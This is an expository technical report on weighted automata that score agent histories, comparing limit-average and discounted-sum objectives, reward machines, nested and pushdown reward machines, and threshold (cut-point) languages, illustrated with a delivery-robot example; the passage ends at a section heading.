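# Weighted and quantitative automata for graded, averaged and discounted agent objectives

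## What is an automaton that scores a history, and how do averaging and discounting differ?

A weighted automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and returns a number, whereas an ordinary finite automaton only accepts or rejects the sequence. Many authors call weighted automata "quantitative automata". Each transition in a weighted automaton has a rational weight, so reading a sequence produces a list of weights, which a fixed rule turns into a single value. For infinite sequences, the most common rules are the limit average and the discounted sum. The limit average, or mean payoff, is the long-run average weight per step. The discounted sum multiplies the weight at step i by λⁱ and adds up the results. The discount factor λ lies between 0 and 1, so early steps count more than later ones.

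The model comes from the study of how to specify and check the behaviour of systems. In *Quantitative Languages*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger use the maximum of the weights for peak power consumption, their sum for energy use and their limit average for average response time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, use a close relative called the reward machine. In both fields the number measures how well a task went. The rule for combining the weights matters because averaging and discounting can rank the same two behaviours in opposite orders.

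### Histories and accept-or-reject automata

A history, or word, is the sequence of event labels that an agent produces. The labels come from a finite alphabet Σ, and histories here are infinite unless the text says otherwise. Take a delivery robot that at every step either makes a delivery (label d) or idles (label i), and consider three of its possible histories:

- H1 has deliveries at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, with an idle step after each.
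- H2 has ten idle steps, 0 to 9, and a delivery at every step from then on.
- H3 has deliveries only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and the later powers of two.

A finite automaton has a finite set of states Q, an initial state, the alphabet Σ, and a set δ of transitions, each leading from one state to another on one label. A run on a history is a path through the states that starts in the initial state and follows the history's labels in order. The automaton is deterministic if every state has exactly one transition for each label, so each history has exactly one run. A nondeterministic automaton may have many runs on the same history.

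For finite words, the automaton accepts if some run ends in one of its designated accepting states. An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance needs another criterion. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite history if some run visits accepting states infinitely often, and the sets of histories these automata can define are the ω-regular languages. The requirement "deliver infinitely often" takes two states, an accepting one that the automaton enters on d and a non-accepting one that it enters on i.

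H1, H2 and H3 all satisfy this requirement. The Büchi automaton does not distinguish between a robot that, from some point on, delivers at every step and one whose idle periods keep doubling in length.

### The weighted automaton and the value of a history

Chatterjee and colleagues define a weighted automaton as a tuple

A = ⟨Q, q_I, Σ, δ, γ⟩

in which the first four entries form a finite automaton with initial state q_I, and γ assigns a rational weight to each transition in δ. They require the automaton to be total: every state has at least one transition for every label, so no history leaves the automaton stuck. A run q₀σ₁q₁σ₂q₂… then has a weight sequence v₀v₁v₂…, where vᵢ is the weight of the transition from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁ on the label σᵢ₊₁. A value function Val maps each weight sequence to a real number. The value of a history w is the supremum over its runs:

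L_A(w) = sup { Val(γ(r)) : r is a run of A on w }

where γ(r) stands for the weight sequence of the run r. The function L_A is the automaton's quantitative language. Chatterjee and colleagues also assume that Val stays bounded when the weights come from a finite set. Together with totality this keeps every value finite.

One state is enough to score the robot. It has a loop on d with weight 1 and a loop on i with weight 0, so the weight sequence records the deliveries. More states are useful when the value of an event depends on earlier events. Suppose a delivery should count only if the robot has picked up a parcel (label p) since its last delivery. An automaton with the states "empty" and "loaded" can score this. The label p leads from empty to loaded with weight 0, d leads from loaded back to empty with weight 1, and d in the empty state has weight 0. On the sequence p, d, d, p, d, the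 automaton produces the weights 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

The supremum matters only for nondeterministic automata. If the robot serves two wards, with label a for a delivery to the first and b for a delivery to the second, the automaton can branch at its first transition into one part that counts only a's and another that counts only b's. On the repeating history a, a, b, a, a, b, …, the run that counts a's averages 2/3 and the run that counts b's averages 1/3, so the history has the value 2/3. This generalises accept-or-reject nondeterminism, where one accepting run is enough, because if accepting runs have the value 1 and the others 0, the supremum is 1 exactly when some run accepts. Some authors take the infimum over runs instead, which would give 1/3 in the two-ward example.

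### Where the model comes from

Marcel-Paul Schützenberger introduced automata with weights in 1961. His weights come from a semiring, a set of values with two operations that behave much like addition and multiplication. The automaton computes the value of a finite word by multiplying the weights along each run and adding the results over all runs. These operations need not be ordinary multiplication and addition, and *Quantitative Simulations by Matrices* (2018) gives two examples. If the weights are probabilities, the automaton multiplies them along each run and sums across runs. If they are worst-case costs, it adds them along each run and takes the maximum across runs.

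Averages over infinite histories do not fit this scheme. Droste and Kuske studied weighted automata with discounted sums over infinite words in 2003, and game theorists have used discounted payoffs since Shapley (1953). In 2008 Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger presented the conference version of *Quantitative Languages*, which keeps the weighted transitions but lets any suitable function of the whole weight sequence determine the value of a run. Their other innovation was to ask about these functions the questions that automata theorists had long asked about accept-or-reject machines. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010) point out in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* that their operations on the rational numbers do not form a semiring.

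### The value functions

For a weight sequence v₀v₁v₂… the main value functions are these:

- Sum, for a finite history of n steps: v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁
- LimSup: lim sup vₙ, which is the largest weight that occurs infinitely often
- Limit average with limit inferior: lim inf (v₀ + … + vₙ₋₁)/n as n grows
- Limit average with limit superior: lim sup (v₀ + … + vₙ₋₁)/n as n grows
- Discounted sum: v₀ + λv₁ + λ²v₂ + λ³v₃ + …

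Applied to the robot's histories, they give:

| Value function | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the first 20 steps | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| LimSup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit average (inferior or superior) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted sum, λ = 0.9 | 5.26 | 3.49 | 3.02 |
| Discounted sum, λ = 0.95 | 10.26 | 11.97 | 4.00 |

Sum is suited to finite histories, since the total grows without bound over an infinite one in all three cases. Its ranking depends on when the counting stops. H1 is ahead of H2 after 19 steps, level with it after 20, and behind from step 22 onwards.

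LimSup gives all three histories the same value because, with weights 0 and 1, it is Büchi acceptance expressed as a number. If every transition into an accepting state has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, a run has LimSup 1 exactly when it visits accepting states infinitely often. LimInf, which uses the limit inferior instead, is 1 only if the weights are 1 from some point on, and only H2 meets that condition.

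Half of H1's steps are deliveries, so its average is 1/2. H2 misses ten deliveries at the start, which lowers its average over the first n steps by 10/n. That loss tends to zero as n grows, so H2's long-run average is 1. H3 has only ten deliveries in its first 1,024 steps, an average below 0.01, and each further doubling of the time adds one more, so its average tends to 0.

### How averaging and discounting come apart

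The discounted sum of H1 is the geometric series 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − λ²), which at λ = 0.9 is 1/0.19, or 5.26. For H2, the series starts at step 10 and sums to λ¹⁰/(1 − λ), or 3.49. A delivery at step 10 is worth only 0.35 of a delivery at step 0, so H2 scores lower than H1 despite its perfect record from step 10 onward. Under the limit average, H2 scores higher.

A larger λ also reverses the discounted ranking. Multiplying both formulas by 1 − λ² shows that H2 scores higher exactly when λ¹⁰(1 + λ) is greater than 1. The left side rises with λ and reaches 1 near λ = 0.936. The robot that delivers every second step from the start therefore scores higher at λ = 0.93, while the robot that starts late and then never misses a step scores higher at λ = 0.94.

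Discounted sums can be compared with averages by multiplying them by 1 − λ, so that a delivery at every step scores exactly 1. H1 then scores 1/(1 + λ) and H2 scores λ¹⁰. As λ approaches 1, these scores tend to 1/2 and 1, which are the limit averages. But no fixed λ below 1 can replace the average for every history, because discounting prefers the half-idle robot in H1 if the late starter in H2 waits long enough. If the late starter idles for 100 steps instead of ten, the crossing point moves to about 0.993, and longer delays push it closer to 1.

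The limit average is prefix-independent, meaning that no finite stretch at the beginning affects it. A robot that idles for a million steps and then delivers at every step scores 1, the same as a robot that delivers from the first step. Discounting instead gives almost no weight to the distant future. When all weights lie between 0 and 1, everything from step n onwards contributes at most λⁿ/(1 − λ), which is about 0.05 for n = 50 and λ = 0.9. When λ is below about 0.891, H3 scores higher than H2, because H3's few early deliveries outweigh H2's permanent perfect service from step 10, even though H3's long-run delivery rate is zero.

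Which of these properties is a defect depends on the task. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that discounting suits continuing tasks badly because it puts short-term gains ahead of long-run performance. In these tasks, such as autonomous monitoring and industrial process control, the agent works without resets. Chatterjee and colleagues give examples where early events should count for more. In one, an investor can deposit 100 dollars in a bank that pays 8 per cent in good times and 2 per cent in bad ones, or in another that pays 6 and 4 per cent, and the discount factor represents inflation. Failures can be scored either way. If a failure symbol has weight 1 and all other symbols have weight 0, a limit average measures the long-run failure rate, while a discounted sum treats an earlier failure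 as worse than a later one.

Some results about discounting depend on the arithmetic of λ, and papers often state them in terms of the base d = 1/λ. Discounting is "integral" when the base is a whole number. A discount factor of 1/2 is integral because its base is 2, but the robot's factor of 0.9 has base 10/9 and is not.

### Why the average needs a limit inferior or superior

A discounted sum always converges when the weights are bounded, but a running average may not. Suppose the robot alternates between delivering and idling in blocks that double in length: one delivery, two idle steps, four deliveries, eight idle steps, and so on. Each new block is longer than all the previous blocks combined, so it always shifts the average substantially.

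At the end of the idle blocks, the robot has made 1 delivery in 3 steps, then 5 in 15, then 21 in 63, which is exactly 1/3 each time. At the end of the delivery blocks after the first, it has made 5 in 7, then 21 in 31, then 85 in 127, which falls towards 2/3. The average keeps swinging between these two levels, so it has no limit. Its limit inferior, the lowest level to which it keeps returning, is 1/3, and its limit superior, the highest such level, is 2/3. The discounted sum of the same history at λ = 0.9 is about 5.20.

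Both versions are in use. In this report, "limit average" means the limit inferior unless stated otherwise. This is the cautious choice for a reward, because the robot gets credit only for the rate it sustains even at its worst recurring moments. The two versions give the same value for H1, H2 and H3, and, when the automaton is deterministic, for every history that settles into a repeating cycle.

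### Decision processes and policies

So far the history has been given, but in practice an agent's choices and chance produce it together. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of environment states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. A labelling function labels each state or transition with the events that occur there, such as "parcel delivered". A policy maps what has happened so far to a probability distribution over actions. Many useful policies are stationary, which means they depend only on the current state.

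A policy in an MDP yields a random history, and the usual goal is to maximise its expected score. For discounted sums, the expectation of the whole sum equals the sum of the expected discounted rewards at each step. For averages, the order in which one takes the expectation and the limit matters. Kazemi and colleagues follow the standard definition, which takes the expected average over N steps and then the limit inferior as N grows. An automaton scores each history separately, which suggests taking the limit inferior first and then the expectation.

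The doubling blocks show how far apart the two can be. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin at the start, then follows either the block pattern above or its mirror image, with deliveries and idle steps exchanged. The chance of a delivery is 1/2 at every step, so the expected average and its limit inferior are both 1/2. Yet both possible histories have a limit inferior of 1/3, so the expected score of a history is 1/3. This policy is rather artificial, and the gap does not affect the optimal value in a finite MDP with bounded rewards. Kazemi and colleagues note that such an MDP has optimal stationary policies whose average reward converges, so the limit inferior, the limit superior and the plain limit all give the same optimal value.

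### Reward machines as deterministic weighted automata

In the simplest reinforcement learning setting, the reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A rule such as "a delivery counts only after a pick-up" breaks this condition if the state records only the robot's position. To describe such rewards, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward machine is a deterministic finite-state machine that reads event labels and emits a reward at each step.

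Precise definitions of a reward machine vary. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "simple" reward machine by a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set F of terminal states, a transition function δᵤ and a reward function δᵣ. At each step the machine reads the set σ of propositions that are true at that moment, moves from its current state u to δᵤ(u, σ) and emits the number δᵣ(u, σ). Apart from its terminal states, it is a Mealy machine, which is a finite-state machine that produces an output on each transition. *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments* (2024) also treats a reward machine as a Mealy machine, but restricts its outputs to integers in a fixed range.

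A reward machine together with a return criterion defines the same kind of function as a deterministic weighted automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues model tasks that never end as simple reward machines without terminal states. The automaton for such a machine has state set Q = U, initial state u₀, and an alphabet consisting of all sets of propositions. For every u and σ, it has a transition from u to δᵤ(u, σ) with weight δᵣ(u, σ). The automaton is total and deterministic because δᵤ is a function. Its only run on a history has the machine's rewards as its weight sequence, so its value is the discounted return under the discounted-sum rule and the average reward under the limit-average rule. The reverse construction turns any deterministic weighted automaton into a reward machine. The correspondence requires the machine's rewards to be rational, because weighted automata have rational weights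 while reward machines allow real ones.

Replacing each terminal state with a state that loops on every label with weight 0 makes every episode infinite. This does not change the discounted return, but it makes the limit average 0 for any episode that reaches such a state, however much reward the agent earned before then.

This matters for the "Boolean" reward machine, the special case that gives a reward only for completing the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, in which a simulated office robot receives 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, and 0 otherwise. Each run of the corresponding automaton contains at most one weight of 1. Without discounting, the total is 1 for success and 0 for failure, which amounts to accepting or rejecting the run. With discounting, completion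 at step t scores λᵗ, so finishing sooner scores higher even though the machine's reward is the same for fast and slow completion. Under the limit average, every history scores 0, so the agent has no incentive to complete the task.

"Boolean" can also describe a reward machine's inputs. When Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024) write in *Numeric Reward Machines* that reward machines accept only Boolean features, they mean true-or-false events, such as reaching the gold, as opposed to a numeric distance. A machine with Boolean inputs can still emit graded rewards. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), the agent must dig up ore and carry it to a market, and the machine gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The return criterion also affects which ore is better. With a discount factor of λ = 0.9, a one-step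 delay outweighs platinum's higher reward, because platinum delivered one step later than gold is worth 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times as much as the gold.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general reward machine, which outputs a reward function over environment transitions instead of a number. The same translation works for this machine in a finite MDP, provided that each label records the full transition (state, action and next state). In all these cases, the reward depends on the history when only the environment's state is considered, but it is Markovian on pairs of an environment state and a machine state. An agent that tracks the machine's state can therefore learn with standard algorithms.

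The correspondence holds for deterministic machines. Kazemi and colleagues also allow nondeterministic reward machines, where the agent picks the machine's next state along with its own action, before seeing what happens later. A weighted automaton takes the supremum over complete runs on a complete history, so which run is best can depend on later events. In the two-ward example, an agent that had to choose at the first step which ward to count could choose wrongly, but the automaton's value would still be that of the better run.

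### Four questions about scoring automata

Four standard questions arise when we compare two specifications or check one against a required level. Let A and B be weighted automata with the same value function, and let v be a rational threshold.

- Nonemptiness: does some history score at least v in A?
- Universality: does every history score at least v in A?
- Inclusion: does B score at least as high as A on every history?
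- Equivalence: do A and B give the same score to every history?

With the one-state robot automaton, a limit average and v = 0.9, the answer to the nonemptiness question is yes, because H2 scores 1. The answer to the universality question is no, because a robot that always idles scores 0.

All four questions have efficient algorithms for deterministic automata. For nondeterministic automata, *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software tool for these problems, lists only nonemptiness as efficiently solvable for both limit averages and discounted sums. The other three questions are undecidable for limit averages and open in general for discounted sums.

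Checking inclusion takes more than comparing weights step by step, as a small example shows. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the energy use of a motor with two limit-average automata. The coarse one, B, allows 0 units per step to stay off, 2 to stay on and 10 for any change of mode. The refined one, A, has an extra state for a gradual change, which uses 5 units in each of two steps. A's average never exceeds B's, so inclusion holds. Yet on the command "slow" followed by "on" forever, B has the weights 10, 2, 2, 2, … and A has 5, 5, 2, 2, …, so A has the larger weight at the second step.

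Changing a single number can also make inclusion fail. If B's allowance for switching off drops from 10 to 4, and the motor switches on and off at alternate steps forever, B averages 7 while A averages 10. If the value of a history were its largest weight instead of its average, inclusion would still hold after this change, because both automata would score 10 on that history.

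## What task quality can these automata express that accept-or-reject machines cannot?

An accept-or-reject automaton sorts histories into two groups, whereas a limit average or a discounted sum can take infinitely many values. A weighted automaton can therefore express how often a system fails, how much energy it uses per step, or how early it finishes a task. But a two-state Büchi automaton can express some requirements that neither averages nor discounted sums can, such as "deliver infinitely often".

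### Failure rates, energy use and early success

Suppose a server either works (label o) or fails (label f) at each step. Instead of its failure rate, a limit-average automaton with two states can measure its outage rate, in which several failures in a row count once. Each entry below gives the next state and the weight:

| State | o | f |
|---|---|---|
| up | up, 0 | down, 1 |
| down | up, 0 | down, 0 |

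A server that fails for four consecutive steps in every ten has the same failure rate, 0.4, as one that fails on four separate steps in every ten. The first has an outage rate of 0.1, because its four consecutive failures count as one outage, and the second has an outage rate of 0.4. Lower is better for both rates.

The refined motor automaton in *Quantitative Languages*, by Chatterjee and colleagues, needs three states, and its weights are units of energy:

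| State | off | on | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | OFF, 0 | ON, 10 | SLOW, 5 |
| ON | OFF, 10 | ON, 2 | SLOW, 5 |
| SLOW | OFF, 5 | ON, 5 | SLOW, 1 |

The limit average of this automaton shows when switching the motor off saves energy. Suppose the motor alternates between k steps on and k steps off. One cycle uses 10 units of energy to switch on, 2 units for each of the next k − 1 steps, and 10 units to switch off, which averages 1 + 9/k units per step. A motor that stays on uses 2 units per step, so switching off saves energy only if k is greater than 9. An accept-or-reject automaton could forbid short on and off periods, but it could not express the trade-off that makes them wasteful.

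A discounted sum with a single reward of 1 on completion is enough to favor early success. At λ = 0.9, completion at step 5 scores 0.59, completion at step 10 scores 0.35, and a task that never ends scores 0.

### Which classes can express which others

Chatterjee and colleagues compare the classes of weighted automata by the functions they can define. One class covers another if it contains, for every automaton of the other class, an automaton that gives the same value to every history. Besides the value functions already described, they consider Sup, the largest weight that occurs anywhere in a run. Their results give the following order:

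| Class of automata | Other classes that cover it |
|---|---|
| Sup | LimInf, LimSup, limit average |
| LimInf | nondeterministic LimSup, nondeterministic limit average |
| Deterministic LimSup | nondeterministic LimSup |
| Nondeterministic LimSup | none |
| Deterministic limit average | nondeterministic limit average |
| Nondeterministic limit average | none |
| Deterministic discounted sum | nondeterministic discounted sum |
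| Nondeterministic discounted sum | none |

Sup and LimInf each have one row because nondeterminism adds nothing to them.

To express Sup as a limit average, an automaton stores the largest weight so far in its state and emits that weight at every step. The stored weight can change only finitely often, so the average converges to its final value. The same construction helps with the Boolean reward machine, whose single reward of 1 has no effect on a limit average. If the machine instead emits 1 at every step after completion, the limit average is 1 for success and 0 for failure, regardless of how fast the agent was.

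LimSup automata cannot express averages or discounted sums because their values always come from the finite set of weights on their transitions. For each weight v, a Büchi automaton can accept exactly the histories with a LimSup value of at least v, so a LimSup score is equivalent to a finite list of accept-or-reject verdicts. Averages and discounted sums can take infinitely many values. A robot that repeatedly idles for j steps and then makes one delivery has an average of 1/(j + 1), which is different for every j. A robot that makes j deliveries and then idles forever has a discounted sum of (1 − λʲ)/(1 − λ), which is also different for every j.

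The example of the robot that makes j deliveries and then stops also shows that limit-average automata cannot express discounted sums. Suppose one could. It has finitely many states, so two different numbers of deliveries must lead to the same set of possible states. Only idle steps follow in both cases, and a limit average does not depend on the weights before that point, so the automaton gives both histories the same value. Their discounted sums differ, which contradicts the assumption.

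### Requirements that averages and discounted sums miss

A score can express an accept-or-reject requirement without using the values 1 and 0, as long as every satisfying history scores at least α and every violating history scores at most some lower number β. Chatterjee and colleagues show that neither averages nor discounted sums meet even this weaker condition for the requirement "deliver infinitely often".

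Discounted sums have no margin because the weight of an event shrinks toward zero the later it occurs. If two histories share their first n labels, their values differ by at most λⁿ(V − v)/(1 − λ), where V and v are the largest and smallest weights of the automaton. A robot that idles for n steps and then delivers forever satisfies the requirement for every n, so it should always score at least α. As n grows, its score comes arbitrarily close to that of a robot that idles forever, so the idle robot must also score at least α. But the idle robot violates the requirement, so there is no margin. With weights 0 and 1 and λ = 0.9, the two scores differ by less than 0.0003 after 100 idle steps.

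The same argument shows that discounted automata cannot express the simpler requirement "deliver at least once", which a Sup automaton expresses with one state. A discounted score for a one-off task always includes some time pressure, because a success that comes late enough scores almost the same as a failure.

Averages have difficulty with this requirement because deliveries can be very rare and still never stop. Let α now be the supremum (least upper bound) of the values that an automaton gives to histories with only finitely many deliveries. Any cycle that the automaton can follow on idle steps alone must average at most α, because a robot could reach that cycle and then idle forever. Now consider a robot that repeats j idle steps and one delivery. In each block, all but a fixed number of steps belong to idle cycles, so the robot's average exceeds α by at most an amount that shrinks to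 zero as j grows. The robot satisfies the requirement for every j, so again there is no margin, and nondeterminism does not help.

The proof works only if the gaps between deliveries can be arbitrarily long. If the requirement were to deliver at least once every 50 steps, the one-state automaton with weights 0 and 1 would give every satisfying history a value of at least 1/50 and every history with finitely many deliveries a value of 0. A limit average can therefore separate service that stops from regular service, but not from arbitrarily rare service.

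### What nondeterminism adds

The opposite requirement, "idle only finitely often", shows why nondeterministic averages are more expressive than deterministic ones. A nondeterministic automaton can express it with three states. In the state "waiting", every label has weight 0, and a run can stay there or move to "committed" at any step. In "committed", each delivery has weight 1, and an idle step leads to a dead end where all weights are 0. If the robot eventually stops idling, the run that commits after the last idle step has average 1. If the robot idles infinitely often, every run has average 0.

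A deterministic automaton cannot postpone this choice until it is safe. Suppose it gave every satisfying history a value of at least α. Then every cycle it can follow on deliveries alone would average at least α. A robot that repeatedly makes j deliveries and then idles for one step violates the requirement, but as j grows, its score would come arbitrarily close to α or exceed it.

Nondeterminism also adds expressive power to discounted sums. If the two-ward example used discounted sums instead of averages, a deterministic automaton could not choose a ward at the start, so it would have to remember how far one ward is ahead relative to the remaining discounted weight. For every rational λ between 1/2 and 1, Chatterjee and colleagues construct a history on which the lead can always be reversed and its rescaled value never repeats. Each of these values would need its own state, so no finite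 deterministic automaton can express this objective.

### When weights of 0 and 1 are enough

Limit-average automata can express differences in reward size through frequency alone. Chatterjee and colleagues prove in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* that any limit-average automaton with rational weights between 0 and 1 has an equivalent that uses only the weights 0 and 1.

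Their construction rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and carries the remainder to the next step. If all weights are multiples of 1/n, each state of the new automaton records a state of the old one and a remainder from 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. At each step, the new automaton adds the old weight to the remainder. If the result is at least 1, it emits 1 and subtracts 1 from the result. Otherwise it emits 0. For a delivery worth 2/3 at every step, the remainders after each step are 2/3, 1/3, 0 and the emitted weights are 0, 1, 1, after which the pattern repeats. The old and new totals differ by less than 1, so the difference between the averages tends to zero.

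The new automaton has n times as many states, and it is deterministic if the old one was. A reward machine that outputs only 0 and 1 can therefore express every average-reward objective with rational rewards between 0 and 1.

Discounting makes the timing of each reward matter, so this method fails. Chatterjee and colleagues give a single-state counterexample in which the letter a has weight (1 + λ)/2 and b has weight 0. At λ = 0.9, a has weight 0.95, so a history with one a followed only by b's is worth 0.95. An automaton with weights 0 and 1 cannot emit 1 on the initial a, because that history would then be worth at least 1. It must emit 0 there, so it gives the history with a at every step at most 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while the original automaton gives it 9.5.

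### How this compares with reward machines

A reward machine with numerical rewards is already graded. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses one in which a robot must visit two offices in a fixed order and then return to its starting point. The machine emits rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for these stages. With a discount factor of λ = 0.9, a robot that completes the stages at steps 10, 20 and 30 scores 1.02, while one that visits the offices at steps 5 and 10 but never returns scores 1.29. An accept-or-reject automaton for the whole task would accept only the robot that finishes.

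*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) calls a Mealy machine a "finite reward automaton" if its set of possible outputs is finite, and a "reward machine" if that set is infinite. The distinction matters little when the alphabet is finite, because a finite machine then has finitely many transitions, so it emits only finitely many different numbers.

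Weighted automata add nondeterminism to this model, along with a theory for comparing specifications. Nondeterminism allows an average-based score for "idle only finitely often", which no reward machine with numerical outputs can express. With the theory, one can ask whether one specification always scores at least as high as another, or whether some automaton of a given type can express a task.

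Deterministic weighted automata correspond exactly to reward machines with rational rewards, so weighted automata do not add finer rewards or more memory. An agent also cannot use a nondeterministic automaton directly as a source of step-by-step rewards, because the best run may depend on later events.

Krug and Neider extend reward machines by replacing event labels with formulas about the environment's state, such as a range for the robot's coordinates. Their symbolic reward machines need no separate labelling function, but they must still be deterministic, so they lack the choice between runs that weighted automata have.

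### Average response time and nested automata

*Quantitative Languages* lists average response time among the uses of the limit average. The averaging step fits, but each weight would have to be an entire response time, and a response can take arbitrarily long. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop (2015), in *Nested Weighted Automata*, point out that a limit-average automaton cannot score above its largest weight. If that weight is at most W, the automaton cannot produce the correct value for a history that repeats a request, W idle steps and a grant, because the average response time is W + 1.

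Their nested weighted automaton has two levels. A master automaton reads the whole infinite history and, at each transition, starts one of several subordinate automata, which the paper calls slave automata. The subordinate automaton reads a finite stretch of the history from that position, stops in an accepting state and returns a number. This number becomes the weight of the master's transition, and the master's value function combines these weights. A transition can also be silent, in which case it returns no number and does not count towards the average.

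To compute average response time, a master automaton with one state takes the limit average of the values its subordinate automata return. At every request, the master starts a subordinate automaton that adds 1 per step until the next grant. The master's other transitions are silent, so it divides by the number of requests, not the number of steps. If a history repeats request, request, grant, idle, the subordinate automata return 2 and 1 in each cycle, and the average is 1.5. If a request is never granted, its subordinate automaton runs forever, so the history has no accepting run and receives the worst possible value, an infinite response time.

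The number of subordinate automata that run at once can also grow without bound. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, n requests of each of two types arrive before the grants, so 2n subordinate automata run in parallel. *Quantitative Automata under Probabilistic Semantics* (2016) considers a restricted version with at most k requests between any two grants, which limits how many subordinate automata run at once. *Bidirectional Nested Weighted Automata* (2017) adds subordinate automata that read backwards through the history.

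Nesting adds expressive power to weighted automata, though not to accept-or-reject ones, because the subordinate automata can return an unlimited range of numbers. If they return a maximum, a minimum or a sum with a fixed cap, only finitely many values are possible, and a single weighted automaton with silent transitions can replace the nested one. It branches over the possible return values, uses one as a weight immediately, and then checks that the rest of the history produces that value. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the subordinate automata. Nonemptiness is PSPACE-complete in these cases, so an algorithm can decide it using polynomial memory but probably not in polynomial time.

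For average response time, the sums are non-negative and unbounded. Shorter response times are better, so the question is whether some history has an average at or below a given bound. Negating the weights turns this into the usual nonemptiness question, which Chatterjee and colleagues prove is decidable with exponential memory. If the total size of the subordinate automata stays below a fixed constant, as it does for response time, the problem has the same complexity as nonemptiness for ordinary accept-or-reject automata.

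When sums can include both positive and negative weights, no algorithm can decide in general whether some history keeps every returned sum at or below a given bound, even for deterministic nested automata. Universality is also undecidable for nondeterministic nested automata with a limit average at the top, whatever value function the subordinate automata use. The subordinate automata can return 0 or 1 immediately, so the nested automata can reproduce every limit-average automaton with weights 0 and 1, for which universality is already undecidable.

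### Tasks that need counters or a stack

In some tasks the reward depends on an unbounded count. Suppose an agent sees event A some number of times, then B, and must then see C exactly as often as it saw A. A reward machine would need a different state for every possible number of A's. A sum automaton can compute the difference between the two counts, with weight 1 for A and −1 for C, but it cannot give a reward only when the counts match.

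*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) addresses such tasks with a counter machine that also outputs rewards. With two or more counters, this type of machine can simulate any computer program. That generality can make learning harder, because the agent's policy may need a separate entry for every combination of counter values.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more limited extension, a reward machine with a single stack. At each transition the machine reads its state, the current label and the top symbol of the stack. It then emits a reward, moves to a new state and replaces the top symbol with a possibly empty string. Deterministic pushdown reward machines can express more than counting machines with one counter and less than those with two.

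Suppose an agent in a maze must find a treasure and return along the same path. On the way in, the machine pushes each move onto the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the one on top of the stack, which the machine then removes. Matching moves in reverse order is a form of nesting, and the machine needs the stack for it because no finite set of states can store a path of unlimited length.

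A policy that depends on the whole stack can be very large. With four directions and paths of up to ten moves, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define top-k policies, which depend only on the top k symbols. For k = 1, the maze agent needs to distinguish only five cases, the four directions and an empty stack. This is enough because the top symbol determines the next step back. Counters do not avoid this growth in general. To recognise a string of n binary symbols followed by its reversal, a counting machine needs a number of counter configurations exponential in n.

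The paper also gives a test for whether a top-k policy is good enough. If all situations that agree on the environment state, the machine state and the top k symbols have the same optimal value and best actions, then ignoring the rest of the stack loses no value. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because with discounting and a reward only at the exit, a longer return path has a lower value even when the next move is the same.

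Varricchione and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The agent that saw only the top of the stack learned the task of matching A's and C's, as did a counting agent that also learned from hypothetical experience with other counter values. The agent with the full stack and the counting agent with plain Q-learning improved only late in training.

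The small policy had a larger advantage in the mazes. The top-of-stack agent solved mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while the full-stack agent and the plain counting agent solved only the smallest. The counting agent with hypothetical experience solved none. Part of this gap is due to computing time, because the counting machine needed exponentially many additions to encode the path as one large number, and episodes ended at a time limit.

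In a delivery task, agents trained on four deliveries per episode completed eight in testing. They used a hierarchical version of the algorithm, which divides the task into subtasks.

In the last experiment, set in a continuous environment, the agent touched eight numbered balls and then had to reproduce their odd-even pattern in reverse order. The agent with the pushdown machine learned the task on both maps. An agent with a recurrent neural network improved on the smaller map but failed on the larger one. The agents had different information, since the pushdown machine supplied the relevant memory, while the recurrent network had to learn what to remember.

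## When does a pass mark turn a score back into an accept-or-reject specification?

A pass mark turns a score into an accept-or-reject requirement. A history passes if it scores at least the mark and fails otherwise. However, the set of passing histories may be too complicated for any finite automaton to recognise. With limit averages, this happens even for the one-state robot automaton. With discounted sums, whether this happens depends on the base d = 1/λ. If d is a whole number, a finite automaton can check any rational pass mark, but for every other rational d there are cases that no finite automaton can check.

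The difference matters because there are standard algorithms for ω-regular requirements. They find a policy that meets such a requirement by pairing the states of the automaton with those of the environment and solving an accept-or-reject problem on the pairs. The same algorithms work for a graded objective if a finite automaton can check its pass mark.

### Cut-point languages

For an automaton with quantitative language L and a threshold η, the cut-point language is the set of histories that reach the threshold:

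{ w : L(w) ≥ η }

Cut-point languages of Sup, LimSup and LimInf automata are always ω-regular. Chatterjee and colleagues show that those of limit-average and discounted-sum automata need not be, even if the automaton is deterministic. Conversely, some ω-regular requirements, such as "deliver infinitely often", are not cut-point languages of any limit-average or discounted-sum automaton.

### Why a finite automaton cannot check an average

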